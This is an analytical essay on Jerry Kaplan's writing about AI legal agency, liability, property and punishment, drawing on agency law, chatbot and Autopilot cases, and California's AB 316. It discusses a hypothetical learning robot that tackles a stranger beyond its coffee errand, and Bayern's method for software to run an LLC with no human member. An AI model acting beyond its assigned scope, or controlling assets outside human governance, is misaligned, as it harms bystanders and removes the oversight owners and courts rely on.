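# Jerry Kaplan on legal agency, liability and rights for AI systems

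## What does Kaplan ask about machines that act for people?

Jerry Kaplan (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who has written since 2015 on how the law should treat machines that act for people. He earned a bachelor's degree in the history and philosophy of science from the University of Chicago in 1972 and a doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1979, according to the bookseller Hugendubel. According to *Jerry Kaplan*, a biography from Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, he co-founded Teknowledge, an early seller of expert systems (programs that apply the rules human specialists use), which went public in 1986, and in 1987 became founding chief executive of GO Corporation, a pioneer of tablet computers. The auction site Onsale followed in 1994 and the games site Winster.com in 2004. He now teaches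 at Stanford as an adjunct lecturer in computer science and international policy. None of his degrees is in law, but he took up these questions at Stanford's law school, where he was a fellow of CodeX, a center for legal informatics, by February 2015. Bay (2017), in *Jerry Kaplan Presents Artificial Intelligence*, still gives him that title.

The law already has rules for people who act through other people. Someone who hires a broker or a driver is responsible for only some of what that person does, and courts have had centuries to work out which acts those are. Kaplan asks what happens to those rules when the helper is a machine. He asks who pays if it hurts someone, and whether it can sign a contract, own anything or commit a crime. Versions of these questions appear in three of his books.

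### The books and their questions

Much of *Humans Need Not Apply* (August 2015) is about jobs and wealth, but Kaplan also introduces the "synthetic intellect", his term for a system that learns from data and acts on what it has learned. In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, an excerpt published in *Fortune*, Kaplan (2015) imagines a household robot that goes out for coffee and commits an assault on the way. He asks who is to blame and how anyone could punish the machine.

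Other examples from the book involve no injury. Bay (2015), in *Jerry Kaplan's New Book Gets Quick Traction*, quotes him on a driverless car that takes the parking space another driver was waiting for, and on a robot that buys the last dozen muffins in front of a hungry crowd. The trouble is that the machine's owner can outcompete other people for something scarce, because a machine can wait longer or move faster than a person. In a December 2016 talk, the Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Kaplan gave the real example of ticket scalpers who use programs to buy up tickets to a popular concert the moment sales open. He thought people would demand laws against it if they could see the robots cutting into the line.

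An undated Stanford Law School announcement for another of Kaplan's talks includes questions closer to the legal difficulty. May your home robot deliver your absentee ballot? May it vote for you, following your instructions? What if you let it decide whom to vote for? The errand hardly changes, but the owner hands over more of the decision with each question.

The second book, *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016), has a chapter on law. When a member of the December 2016 audience asked at what point a learning machine becomes a legal entity like a company, Kaplan recast the question as which legal framework suits machines whose owners could not necessarily have predicted their actions. He declined to answer in full that night and referred the questioner to the book, where he also tells the history of the corporation.

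The third is Kaplan's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on programs that produce new text, images, music and software. He abbreviates "generative AI program" to GAI, and the sixth chapter bears the title "The Legal Status of GAIs". The catalog of the USI Library, at the University of Southern Indiana, lists its six questions:

- Can a program enter into agreements and contracts?
- Should people bear full responsibility for what their intelligent agents do?
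- Should a GAI have legal rights, such as the right to own property?
- Can a GAI commit a crime?
- How can anyone hold it accountable for one?
- Why can't we just program GAIs to obey the law and other rules?

Most of this list already appears in the abstract of Kaplan's February 2015 CodeX talk, Bay Area Science's *The Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The abstract covers whether an AI system can be an agent under the law, whether it can be criminally liable, whether punishment is possible, and what would follow if it owned assets. It also covers whether a machine could be the principal, the party for whom others act. That question has no heading of its own in 2024.

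The sixth question is not on the 2015 list. In December 2016 Kaplan had made the matter sound easy. Discussing HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he asked the Carnegie Council audience how hard it could be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is not a good idea, though he added that researchers were still working out how to do such things sensibly. By 2024 he had given the problem its own heading. In the next chapter, on regulation, he also asks whether free-speech law protects GAIs and whether anyone can copyright their output. These two questions suit generative systems in particular and don't arise for a robot that fetches coffee, since it publishes nothing.

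### Four legal ideas

In law, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal* and can bind the principal by its actions. If a gallery sends a buyer to an auction and the buyer wins a painting, the gallery owes the price. Programmers use "agent" more loosely, for any software that carries out tasks with some independence. Calling a program an agent in this sense leaves open whether it can legally bind anyone.

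*Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong that someone else commits. A bakery is liable when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, even if it chose the driver with care and never told anyone to speed.

*Product liability* makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm it causes. In *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), a Carnegie Council talk given that January, Kaplan uses the example of a self-driving car. If the car performs below the standard it is supposed to meet, the manufacturer is responsible. Product liability depends on a fault in a thing, while vicarious liability depends on a wrongful act by a person. A machine that learns fits neither description comfortably, because it is a thing but people complain about something it did.

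*Legal personhood* is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. According to the news site Local News Matters, only persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, and the law recognizes both humans ("natural persons") and entities it creates ("artificial persons"). A corporation can rent an office in its own name, and the landlord can sue it for unpaid rent. In *Autonomous Organizations*, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern uses the term for "only the most basic legal capabilities" in contract, property and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). In this sense, a legal person need not have a vote, a conscience or any claim to sympathy. Kaplan uses the term similarly. In December 2016 he called personhood a shorthand for rights and responsibilities that go together, and he expected robots to receive some version of it "as a matter of expediency".

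### Machines without minds

Despite such talk, Kaplan does not think machines are becoming people, and his legal views make little sense without his account of what the machines are.

In January 2016 Kaplan told the Carnegie Council audience that AI extends the history of automation. His favorite illustration is the word "calculator", which once meant a trained, well-paid person, usually a woman, who did sums all day. When machines began to outperform these people around the Second World War, observers thought the machines were intelligent, which nobody thinks now. Kaplan expected people to change their minds in the same way about machines that drive and translate. A human translator learns two languages and the cultures behind them, whereas the translation program of 2016 found correlations across millions of texts paired with their translations. Kaplan said the program's output could be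 nearly as good even though it understood nothing.

Kaplan also argued against the fear that machines will outgrow people and take over. He saw engineers picking different tools for different jobs in the field's famous successes, which included chess in 1997, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, self-driving cars, and the board game Go in 2016. He compared outsiders who see one thing getting steadily smarter to someone who cannot see into a kitchen full of gadgets and imagines a single brilliant mechanical chef. If no single ability is growing from each success to the next, there is no trend to project toward superintelligence. In December 2016 he said there was "not a shred of evidence" that the field was on such a path. When a questioner pressed him about the next hundred years, he conceded that he could not say what would happen in a century or two, but said superintelligence would take something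 very different from the methods of the day.

Seven years later, Kaplan could no longer use the kitchen argument, because he had come to think that one system could do nearly everything. "Generative AI is quite different, in that it's much more general," he told Publishers Weekly in January 2024. The same system could draft a college essay, explain how to change a tire and diagnose an illness. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he asks whether researchers have reached artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and answers "a qualified yes".

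His reasons go beyond the number of tasks. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, breaks text into small units and gives each one an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places the unit relative to all the others on hundreds or thousands of scales. Simple arithmetic on these lists gives striking results:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Kaplan points out that a dictionary also explains words by their relation to other words, and he concludes that embeddings are a reasonable way to represent meaning. A model that takes in the meaning of a question, selects the meaning of an answer and puts it into words seems to him a fair case of general intelligence. This is a bigger change in his view than the phrase "qualified yes" suggests. In 2016 he denied that a translation program understood anything, because it only extracted patterns from text. Embeddings are also patterns extracted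 from text, so he has changed his mind about what such patterns can amount to.

Kaplan writes that GAIs are "synthetic brains" for all practical purposes, but that they have no desires, emotions or independent goals: "there's no one home." In 2016 he dismissed the threat of a takeover because machines were not general, and in 2024, when he considered them general, he still dismissed it because they do not want anything. He calls the worry about human extinction "vastly overblown" in the book. In an interview for Huawei's *This is gonna change everything*, he called the idea of AI coming alive and taking over "silly" and a pause in development "a big mistake".

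The new support looks weaker than the old one. Kaplan writes that these programs can behave as if they had goals, given the right training data and instructions, and a program that pursues a goal someone gave it can do damage without wanting anything. He replies that designers should build in off switches and circuit breakers, which he thinks will not be hard, and that a machine able to wipe out humanity would take enormous deliberate effort to build. This addresses extinction but not the smaller harms, which are the ones that come before a judge.

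### Why the law still has a problem

If a GAI isn't conscious, the law could perhaps treat it like a toaster and blame any harm on the owner's misuse or the maker's bad work. Kaplan expects more trouble than that because these machines learn. In the 2015 excerpt, Kaplan describes a synthetic intellect as forming its own internal representations from the examples it meets. Two machines of the same model can therefore behave differently, for the same reason that identical twins are not the same person. A machine may do something that neither its owner nor its maker ordered or foresaw, even if the owner gave a harmless instruction and the maker met every reasonable standard.

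Kaplan thinks this legal question arises even if the machine isn't conscious. He defines a *moral agent* as anything that can recognize the moral consequences of its acts and act independently. As proof that such an agent need be neither human nor conscious, he points to the law's treatment of corporations, citing the BP Deepwater Horizon case, which arose from the 2010 oil spill. "Recognize" is an awkward word because it normally describes something a mind does. He probably means that the system picks out situations in which an act would be wrong and adjusts its behavior. That would fit his December 2016 remark that machines "don't have to be ethical; they just have to behave ethically". He acknowledges the vocabulary problem in the excerpt, saying that he uses technical jargon to avoid talking about machines as if they were people, and that otherwise he would simply say they think and act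 on their own experience.

Two of Kaplan's claims are in tension. In the December 2016 talk, he called machines going off on their own "a design mistake" and an engineering problem. If every unwanted act is a design mistake, product liability should cover most of the harm, and the law needs few additions. But a few minutes later he asked what framework could handle machines whose owners could not predict their acts, and he compared those machines to dogs. Both descriptions could apply, but to different accidents. How much new law Kaplan needs depends on how many accidents happen without an identifiable design fault, and he gives no estimate.

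In the 2024 book, Kaplan predicts that GAIs will act for people more often, as assistants that negotiate commitments such as meetings and vacation bookings for their owners, and as electronic lawyers that plead before electronic arbitrators. He imagines people deputizing such systems in emergencies, for instance to land a damaged plane in a hurricane. He also predicts that GAIs will keep learning while in use, so a maker's tests before sale would become a less and less reliable guide to how they behave later. He warns that he will likely be wrong about "some or most" of what he says. If he is right, the typical case would shift from physical injury, as when the robot of 2015 knocked a man down, to disputes such as whether an owner has to pay for the wrong vacation an assistant booked.

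## Who is liable when a machine acting for someone causes harm?

Kaplan gave his fullest answer in the 2015 story of the coffee robot, which he set up so that nobody is obviously to blame. The owner lives in Greenwich Village and sends the robot across the street to Starbucks. Its maker gave it general principles of behavior, and it learns the finer points by watching people. Without the owner's knowledge, it recently saw a crowd admire a bystander for holding down a purse snatcher until the police came. On its way to the coffee shop, it sees a man grapple with a woman and take her purse. It treats this as a robbery, wrestles the man to the ground and calls 911. But the man is her husband, and the two were tussling over the car keys. They insist that the police arrest the robot's owner for assault.

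The owner's lawyer argues that the robot was to blame, not the owner. The lawyer says the owner bought the machine in good faith and used it for its intended purpose, so the company that sold it should be held responsible. The company's lawyers reply that the company took due care and met all reasonable standards of product liability, and that nothing like this had happened in millions of hours of use. They compare the incident to a self-driving car falling into a newly opened sinkhole.

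Kaplan lets both defenses stand and calls the result a "liability gap". A man has been the victim of an assault, and existing rules supply nobody to answer for it. (The judge in the story fills the gap by sentencing the robot itself, on a precedent from the slave codes.)

The gap exists partly because Kaplan stipulates that the company wins, and the sinkhole comparison is a poor reason for that outcome. A sinkhole comes from outside the car, whereas the robot's mistake came from a learning system that the company designed and sold. A competent lawyer for the husband would ask why a machine for fetching drinks could learn from a single example to use force on strangers, when it could have called the police and stood back. The clean record shows that the failure is rare, but American courts commonly look at whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, and a design that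 rarely fails can still fail that test. There would be a real gap only if the company had put in every sensible safeguard and the robot tackled the man anyway. That could happen, though probably less often than the story suggests.

### Does it matter what the owner knew?

Kaplan concludes that the robot may have been the owner's legal agent, but because the owner did not know what it was doing, "even as its principal you aren't responsible—it is."

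This is reasonable in criminal law. Assault generally requires a guilty state of mind, and someone who sends a machine out for coffee does not intend to hurt anyone. The couple in the story ask for an arrest, so Kaplan may have had only crime in mind. But he also discusses product liability and compensation for the victim, and there ignorance is the wrong reason to excuse the owner.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of the common law that US judges often consult, gives the usual American rule. An employer is liable for the torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, regardless of what the employer knew. Employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or something else under the employer's control, but not when they follow "an independent course of conduct" that they do not intend to serve any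 purpose of the employer. An unpaid helper counts as an employee if the principal controls how the helper does the work.

If the owner had sent a human assistant who tackled the husband, the owner would have a decent defense, because stopping a robbery is not part of fetching coffee. So Kaplan's conclusion could be right for a human helper, but for a reason he does not give. The test is hard to apply to the robot because it depends on what the helper intended, and Kaplan's considered view is that there is no one inside these machines to intend anything.

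The Restatement also rejects his premise that the robot could be a legal agent. Its official comment, which Kolt (2026) quotes in a law review article on AI agents, states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" under the common law. The next sentence describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a principal or agent has to be a legal person, and a program is neither a human being nor a corporation, so for these purposes it is in the same category as a typewriter or fax machine.

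DeMott, a law professor at Duke, also discusses a case very close to Kaplan's. An employer escapes vicarious liability when an employee injures somebody while on a detour of the employee's own, traditionally called a "frolic". She argues that a program that malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated is not like that employee, so the robot's owner can't use a frolic as a defense. But the husband can't use vicarious liability either, because no employee has committed a tort. He has to show that the owner was careless or that the robot was defective. Kaplan's legal description is therefore wrong, but the gap he identifies remains, because the husband may still have nobody to sue successfully if the owner and the maker were both careful.

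Kolt notes that the Restatement excludes programs as agents only "at present", and that it cites a single article in support while omitting earlier scholarship on the other side. That scholarship includes John Fischer's 1997 proposal that the law treat a computer like a human agent when a principal uses it like one. Others, including Shawn Bayern, oppose treating programs as agents. Bayern thinks agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behavior by algorithms.

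Treating programs as agents would not help the husband in any case because, as Simon Chesterman notes in a passage Kolt quotes, a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Calling the machine an agent could therefore release its user from liability when it does something unexpected, as it does in Kaplan's story. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would use agency law as a list of problems that engineers should design against, such as an agent exceeding its authority. They would not apply it directly to AI agents, which they regard as fundamentally software.

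### Dogs and wolves

By December 2016 Kaplan had a different answer. He described to a Carnegie Council audience another robot sent to Starbucks, which pushes someone off the sidewalk and kills them. He said it would not feel right to charge the owner with murder, but when it came to whether the owner has some responsibility, he said "Of course." This is consistent with his 2015 answer if that answer was only about criminal liability, but the 2015 text doesn't make that distinction, and the later answer is legally sounder.

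Kaplan offered dog ownership as a precedent. If a dog kills someone, its owner is responsible in some circumstances but not others. Kaplan did not say which. Six months earlier, Scherer (2016) had set out the traditional common-law rules in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*. Someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, even if they weren't careless. If Farmer Jones's pet wolf kills a neighbor's chickens, Jones is liable, however tame the wolf had been. If his Chihuahua kills them, the neighbor generally has to show that Jones knew of that dog's dangerous tendencies. Scherer suggests that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like the wolf, and systems with a good safety record like the Chihuahua.

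Given its millions of hours without incident, the coffee robot seems comparable to a Chihuahua, so its owner would pay nothing for the first tackle but would have to pay for the second. The owner's knowledge matters here, as it did in Kaplan's 2015 verdict, but in a different way. Kaplan's robot owner relied on not knowing what the machine was doing at the time. For a dog owner, the test is what they knew about the animal beforehand, so an owner who was at the office during the attack can still be liable if the dog had attacked before.

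The comparison with dogs is weaker here because dogs give their owners some warning. On Kaplan's account, two robots of the same model diverge as they learn. Owners could then learn little from the model's clean record about a robot that watched a citizen's arrest last week, and most would have no way to find out what it had picked up. A duty of supervision could help a little. Scherer mentions that American employers have a duty to take care in hiring and supervising staff, and imagines a similar duty for people who put an AI system in a particular role. An owner who ignored a warning about the robot would then be liable for their own carelessness, whether or not the robot is an agent.

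The wolf rule would close the gap completely, because the husband would recover from the owner without proving fault and nobody would have to decide whether a robot can do wrong. However, careful owners would have to pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and would presumably buy insurance. Kaplan's gap is in this sense a result of choosing fault-based rules, not proof that the robot itself must be responsible.

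### Contracts made by programs

In 2024, Kaplan asked whether a program can enter into agreements and contracts. Before he wrote any of his three books on AI, it was already fairly settled in American law that a program can form a contract but cannot be a party to it.

The main source is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. As DeMott reports, the act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start or respond to a transaction, "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. The official commentary describes the program as a tool of its user, so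 the word "agent" is misleading here. If Kaplan's vacation assistant books a trip, existing law therefore treats the booking as its owner's.

The remaining case is a booking the owner never wanted. When a human agent makes an unwanted deal, courts apply *apparent authority*. The principal must honor the deal if the other side reasonably believed the agent had permission to make it, and the belief came from something the principal did. DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company allowed its agent to hire recital singers only on terms that tied their pay to the takings. The agent promised unconditional payment, as was normal in the business, and the court held the company to it. In a 2006 case, a seller of scrap railcars could not recover $115,757.36 from a company that had contributed to the seller's mistake mainly by giving the buyer an e-mail address at its domain.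 The court's reason was that the seller should have known the address didn't make the buyer a purchasing manager.

If the program is only a tool, there is no agent's authority to examine, but the ordinary law of mistake can produce much the same result. A hotel that receives an unremarkable booking can hold the program's owner to it. Desai and Riedl discuss Jonathan Zittrain's worry about a program that orders a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria that receives such an order has reason to suspect an error, so a court may release the customer. Some businesses resolve errors without going to court. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored the wrong prices that the executive's AI tools had quoted.

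*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about a chatbot's wrong answer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but did not get the reduced fare. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

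The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

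The decision weakens the "robot did it" defense, but it does not resolve Kaplan's hard case. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision does not settle what a company owes if it tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot still gave an answer nobody could have foreseen. Air Canada also did not explain how its chatbot worked. Desai and Riedl point out that many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates, so this one may not have been a learning machine.

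### California bars the defense

California has since barred this defense. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, they may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), gives no example of a defendant who had used such a defense successfully. As an example of an attempt, it cites a news report on *Moffatt* that attributes the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, although the phrase was Rivers's own reading of the airline's argument. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even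 evidence relevant to causation or somebody else's fault. The enacted text addresses this fear by allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

If the husband in the coffee robot case sued in California, the owner's lawyer could no longer say "you didn't do it, the robot did". Under those exceptions, though, the lawyer could still argue that the owner used the robot sensibly and had no warning. The company could still call the tackle an unforeseeable accident, which was already the core of its defense. The husband would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis confirms that the bill does not change the plaintiff's burden of proof. AB 316 rules out Kaplan's answer, that the robot is responsible and its owner is not, as a defense to a civil claim, but it does not close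 the gap he describes.

### Hands off the wheel

Asked in January 2016 who would be liable if a self-driving car crashed, Kaplan told a Carnegie Council audience that it was "not going to be a problem", because product liability would cover it. He advised anyone whose self-driving car was heading for trouble to "push the autopilot button and take your hands off the wheel", and doubted that the person would then be liable.

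This confuses two kinds of car. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot at the time, steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible for driving. A fully self-driving car does all the driving without anyone watching, at least in the conditions it was designed for. Kaplan was talking about self-driving cars, but a few minutes earlier he had said that they were already available and that people could try Tesla's Autopilot at a dealership.

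*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much the difference matters. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

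McGee was not a defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs sued Tesla for defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Tesla blamed McGee, citing the owner's manual and on-screen prompts. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, these told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to override Autopilot at any time. Kaplan advised the opposite.

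Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let the other two go to a jury. McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely, but she reasoned that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one theory of the design defect was that drivers could switch Autopilot on where it was not built to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. The husband in Kaplan's story could similarly argue that the company sold a robot for errands and let it act as a police officer.

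In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and put most of the fault on McGee, the driver who had relied on the machine. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award was $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million in compensation to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Kaplan was right that product liability could reach the manufacturer, but wrong, for this kind of car, that the driver could expect to bear none of the blame. His advice would be much more likely to hold for a car that drives itself and in which no one has a duty to watch the road.

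The verdict also shows that a jury can divide fault, a possibility missing from the coffee story, where each side succeeds in shifting all the blame to the other. If an owner was somewhat careless and a maker's design was somewhat defective, both can be responsible, which leaves no gap in liability.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber filed a brief on July 9 opposing what it regards as an expansion of product liability to include a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the $200 million in punitive damages because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According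 to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If Tesla wins only on punitive damages, the jury's division of fault will stand.

A later case in Texas raises a more basic problem with relying on the autopilot button. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, reports that a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy and killed a 76-year-old woman, whose family sued both Tesla and the driver. The driver blamed Autopilot, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB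 Says*. Kaplan assumes in his coffee story that the machine caused the harm, but when a person and a machine share control, a court may first have to determine which of them was driving.

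## Should an AI system have rights, own property or be punished?

In December 2016, Kaplan predicted to a Carnegie Council audience that robots would probably receive some kind of personhood for the sake of expediency. In the same answer, he made a narrower recommendation that a robot should have to pass the bar before doing certain kinds of legal work and should lose its license if it did something bad. "We need those kinds of systems," he said.

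Neither claim depends on what a machine deserves. Kaplan made them in response to an audience member who had first asked whether machines could become sentient. He called that "fundamentally a religious question" about whether people owe a machine their empathy, and said he did not know the answer. He joked that personhood would not give robots the right to marry your daughter. The rights he has in mind are permissions that come with duties.

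A license of this kind doesn't require personhood. Regulators can ground a model of aircraft without deciding whether it is a legal person, and they could withdraw approval from a legal program in the same way. In 2017 Virginia gave delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian" (Inframethodology, *The Virginia Incident*, 2022). The philosopher David Gunkel, quoted in the post, notes that the legislature was not trying to settle whether robots are persons. If lawmakers can grant permissions one at a time, expediency is a weaker reason for personhood than Kaplan suggests.

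Kaplan's account of learning machines raises a separate problem for licensing. Two robots of the same model may diverge with experience, in which case one robot's exam result is little evidence of the other's competence. If they don't diverge, revoking one robot's license achieves nothing while a thousand identical copies keep practicing.

### Property as a liability shield

Kaplan expects owners to press for their robots to hold assets, and he recommends that the law restrict this. Suppose a robot holds $50,000 in its own name and does $200,000 worth of damage. If only the robot's assets could be used for compensation, its owner would avoid paying the remaining $150,000.

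If the robot alone is liable, the victim collects $50,000 and bears the other $150,000. The owner loses only what they put into the robot. If the owner is also liable for the whole amount, the victim can collect $50,000 from the robot and $150,000 from the owner. The robot's bank account then adds only some bookkeeping, because the victim is no better off than if the owner had held all the money.

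So the robot's property protects its owner only if the law also releases the owner from liability. An owner who expected that release would have good reason to leave the robot with little property. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes this objection to the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A carmaker could argue that the car should pay, which Chesterman calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

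A legislature could require each robot to hold $200,000 or carry that much insurance. That would protect the victim in the example, but the legislature could impose the same requirement on the owner instead. Chesterman recommends financial security of this kind alongside strict duties of oversight, while keeping liability on people and companies.

Corporations already give investors a similar shield, so someone who objects to robots holding property needs to explain why corporations may hold it. Chesterman answers that a corporation is a group of people whose decisions can be traced to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system may be opaque even to the people who made it. He adds that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", holding shareholders liable when someone uses a company for fraud or injustice.

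Companies and robots also differ in who can be sued. When a delivery company's driver hits a cyclist, limited liability protects the shareholders, but the cyclist can still sue the driver personally. If a robot that owns its own assets hits the cyclist, there is no driver to sue. Once the robot's money runs out, the cyclist has to show that someone less directly involved was at fault, which is the problem the coffee-robot case began with.

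### A company run by software

A rule against robots owning property might not achieve much, because a company can own property and software may be able to run a company. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American business form. An LLC's owners, called members, set its internal rules in an operating agreement. The method has four steps:

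1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the machine, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can still buy a house, sign a contract or file a lawsuit, but no human being governs it from inside. The program controls a legal person without becoming one, which for most practical purposes has the same effect. The program doesn't need to be especially clever. Bayern thinks an online broker of computing power would be enough, provided someone arranges for a lawyer to respond if the company is sued.

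The dispute is mostly about the fourth step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. New York's statute allows a company to go without members for 180 days or for another period set in the operating agreement. Matthew Scherer, who proposed the wolf and Chihuahua rules for AI, replies that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left.

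As a fallback, Bayern proposes that the founder create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company then has a member, as the statute requires, but neither has a human member. This version seems harder to challenge because it does not depend on a contested reading of the 90-day rule.

Bayern's other defense is that hardly anyone would be in a position to object. He asks whether a woman who sells her house to an LLC and later learns that a robot runs it should get the house back and keep the money. Probably not, but she is a convenient example because she has been paid. Someone injured by the LLC's robot, with damages greater than the LLC's assets, would have a strong reason to challenge the whole arrangement and seek compensation from the founder. Bayern accepts that the company would remain subject to outside regulation and that a state could sue to dissolve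 it.

LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, credits Bayern with showing that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood this way. LoPucki opposes the idea, writing in a line that Bayern quotes that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting it. Restricting robot property, as Kaplan wishes to do, would therefore mean changing company law, for example by requiring every LLC to have a human member who can overrule the software.

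### Can a penalty teach a robot anything?

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week and spent it on an online marketplace. Its purchases, which went to a Swiss gallery for display, included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the program and the goods, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

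The judge in Kaplan's coffee-robot story orders the robot's memory erased, to remove what it learned from watching the purse snatcher's capture, and gives the robot for twelve months to the man it tackled. Kaplan notes that this mainly punishes the owner and compensates the victim, and he asks whether the judge has done justice to the robot.

Kaplan bases his answer on goals, which he says humans, corporations and machines have in common. Prison obstructs a person's goals. A corporation usually exists to make money, so courts fine it, and they can also void its contracts, exclude it from markets, put it under outside supervision or close it down. In Big Think's *If Your Robot Commits Murder, Should You Go to Jail?*, Kaplan says a robot that learns would learn that a certain act defeats its purpose and would stop doing it. He even suggests that it might be enough for a machine to see other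 instances of itself held to account.

The robot's sentence in Kaplan's own story does not work like this. The robot's task is to fetch things for whoever has charge of it, and fetching the husband's coffee for a year does not obstruct that goal. Erasing its memory may well prevent another tackle, but as a repair rather than a punishment. It also removes any experience from which the robot could have learned that tackling people leads to trouble.

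A penalty can change a machine's behavior only if somebody designed the machine to take penalties into account. A fine, for example, would not affect a navigation system that has no variable for money. Abbott and Sarch think it likely that AI "as currently operated and envisioned" will not respond to punishment, although they accept that a responsive system is possible in theory. They add that programming a machine in advance to obey the law would probably work better than having it adapt after a conviction.

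They do find that punishing AI might deter one group, the people who build, own and use it. If a court orders the destruction of a profitable system, its developers lose money and will presumably take more care with the next one. But that is a reason to make the developers pay, which a court can do without convicting the AI system.

### What BP's guilty plea proves

Kaplan cites BP as evidence that an offender need not be human or conscious. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Beyond Profits* (2012), the company pleaded guilty that November to 14 criminal charges over the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 workers. The $4.5 billion settlement included a $1.256 billion criminal fine.

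In the Big Think video, Kaplan says corporations can commit crimes "independent of the people in the corporation", and that BP faced charges which people at BP did not necessarily face. Prosecutors also charged the two top rig supervisors with 11 counts of manslaughter each, and a former vice president with obstructing Congress. The manslaughter charges later failed, so BP has a criminal record for the deaths but no individual went to prison for them. Kaplan is right that a company can be guilty when no employee is convicted.

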